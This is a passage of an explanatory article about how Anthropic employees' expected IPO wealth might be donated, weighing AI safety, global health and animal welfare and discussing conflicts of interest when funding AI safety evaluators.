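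This reasoning depends on the money arriving. A charity that hires staff because it expects gifts may have to lay them off if the shares collapse, as some groups did after FTX failed. Kaufman expects the consequences to be less severe this time, because employees will be giving away shares they earned legitimately, and no court would make charities return them. Sam Anschell of Coefficient has urged organisations to prepare for more press attention and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money comes.

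Anthropic has also begun to give in ways that encourage charities to use its products. It pays members of its Claude Corps to work at nonprofits, and at least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free credits for its AI model, Claude (Fortune, 2026). The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude for work such as screening possible vaccines, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). These gifts may do a lot of good, but they also get charities used to Anthropic's software, and some will presumably pay for it later.

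In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed the Public Benefit Fund but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who thought success in business had made them wise about charity. He recommended giving to existing, effective nonprofits. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games".

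### AI safety, global health or animals?

The people who will give the money away have different plans. Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press that she expected more support for research on disease and for sharing the prosperity AI creates. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety and to organisations connected with effective altruism. Some of these organisations help animals that most donors overlook, and Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes such charities preparing for a windfall. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animals. Peter Singer called the boom "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty.

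The amount of money strengthens Singer's case, even for people who rank AI safety first. Nine funders expected to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. If donors gave an extra $40 billion a year and a quarter of it went to AI safety, the field's budget would grow more than sixfold, but funders already say too few organisations can use large sums. The same $10 billion could give $1,000 each to ten million poor households. Animal charities have much smaller budgets than health charities, so the first few hundred million dollars could transform their work, but they would probably run out of good projects sooner.

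The risk of bias is another reason for Anthropic's employees to give to health or animals, since a charity that distributes bed nets doesn't have to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe. An employee who planned to give $10 million to an evaluator could instead give it to charities GiveWell recommends, while a donor with no AI shares moved $10 million from those charities to the evaluator. Each cause would receive the same amount as before, and the evaluator wouldn't have to worry about offending a donor at Anthropic.

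Such a swap needs donors who trust one another and enough money that doesn't come from AI. It would also be strange to ask this of people who joined Anthropic because they thought AI might kill everyone, and who know more about the subject than most donors. But they could use that knowledge to fund technical research on making AI safe, which would require them to judge their own employer much less.
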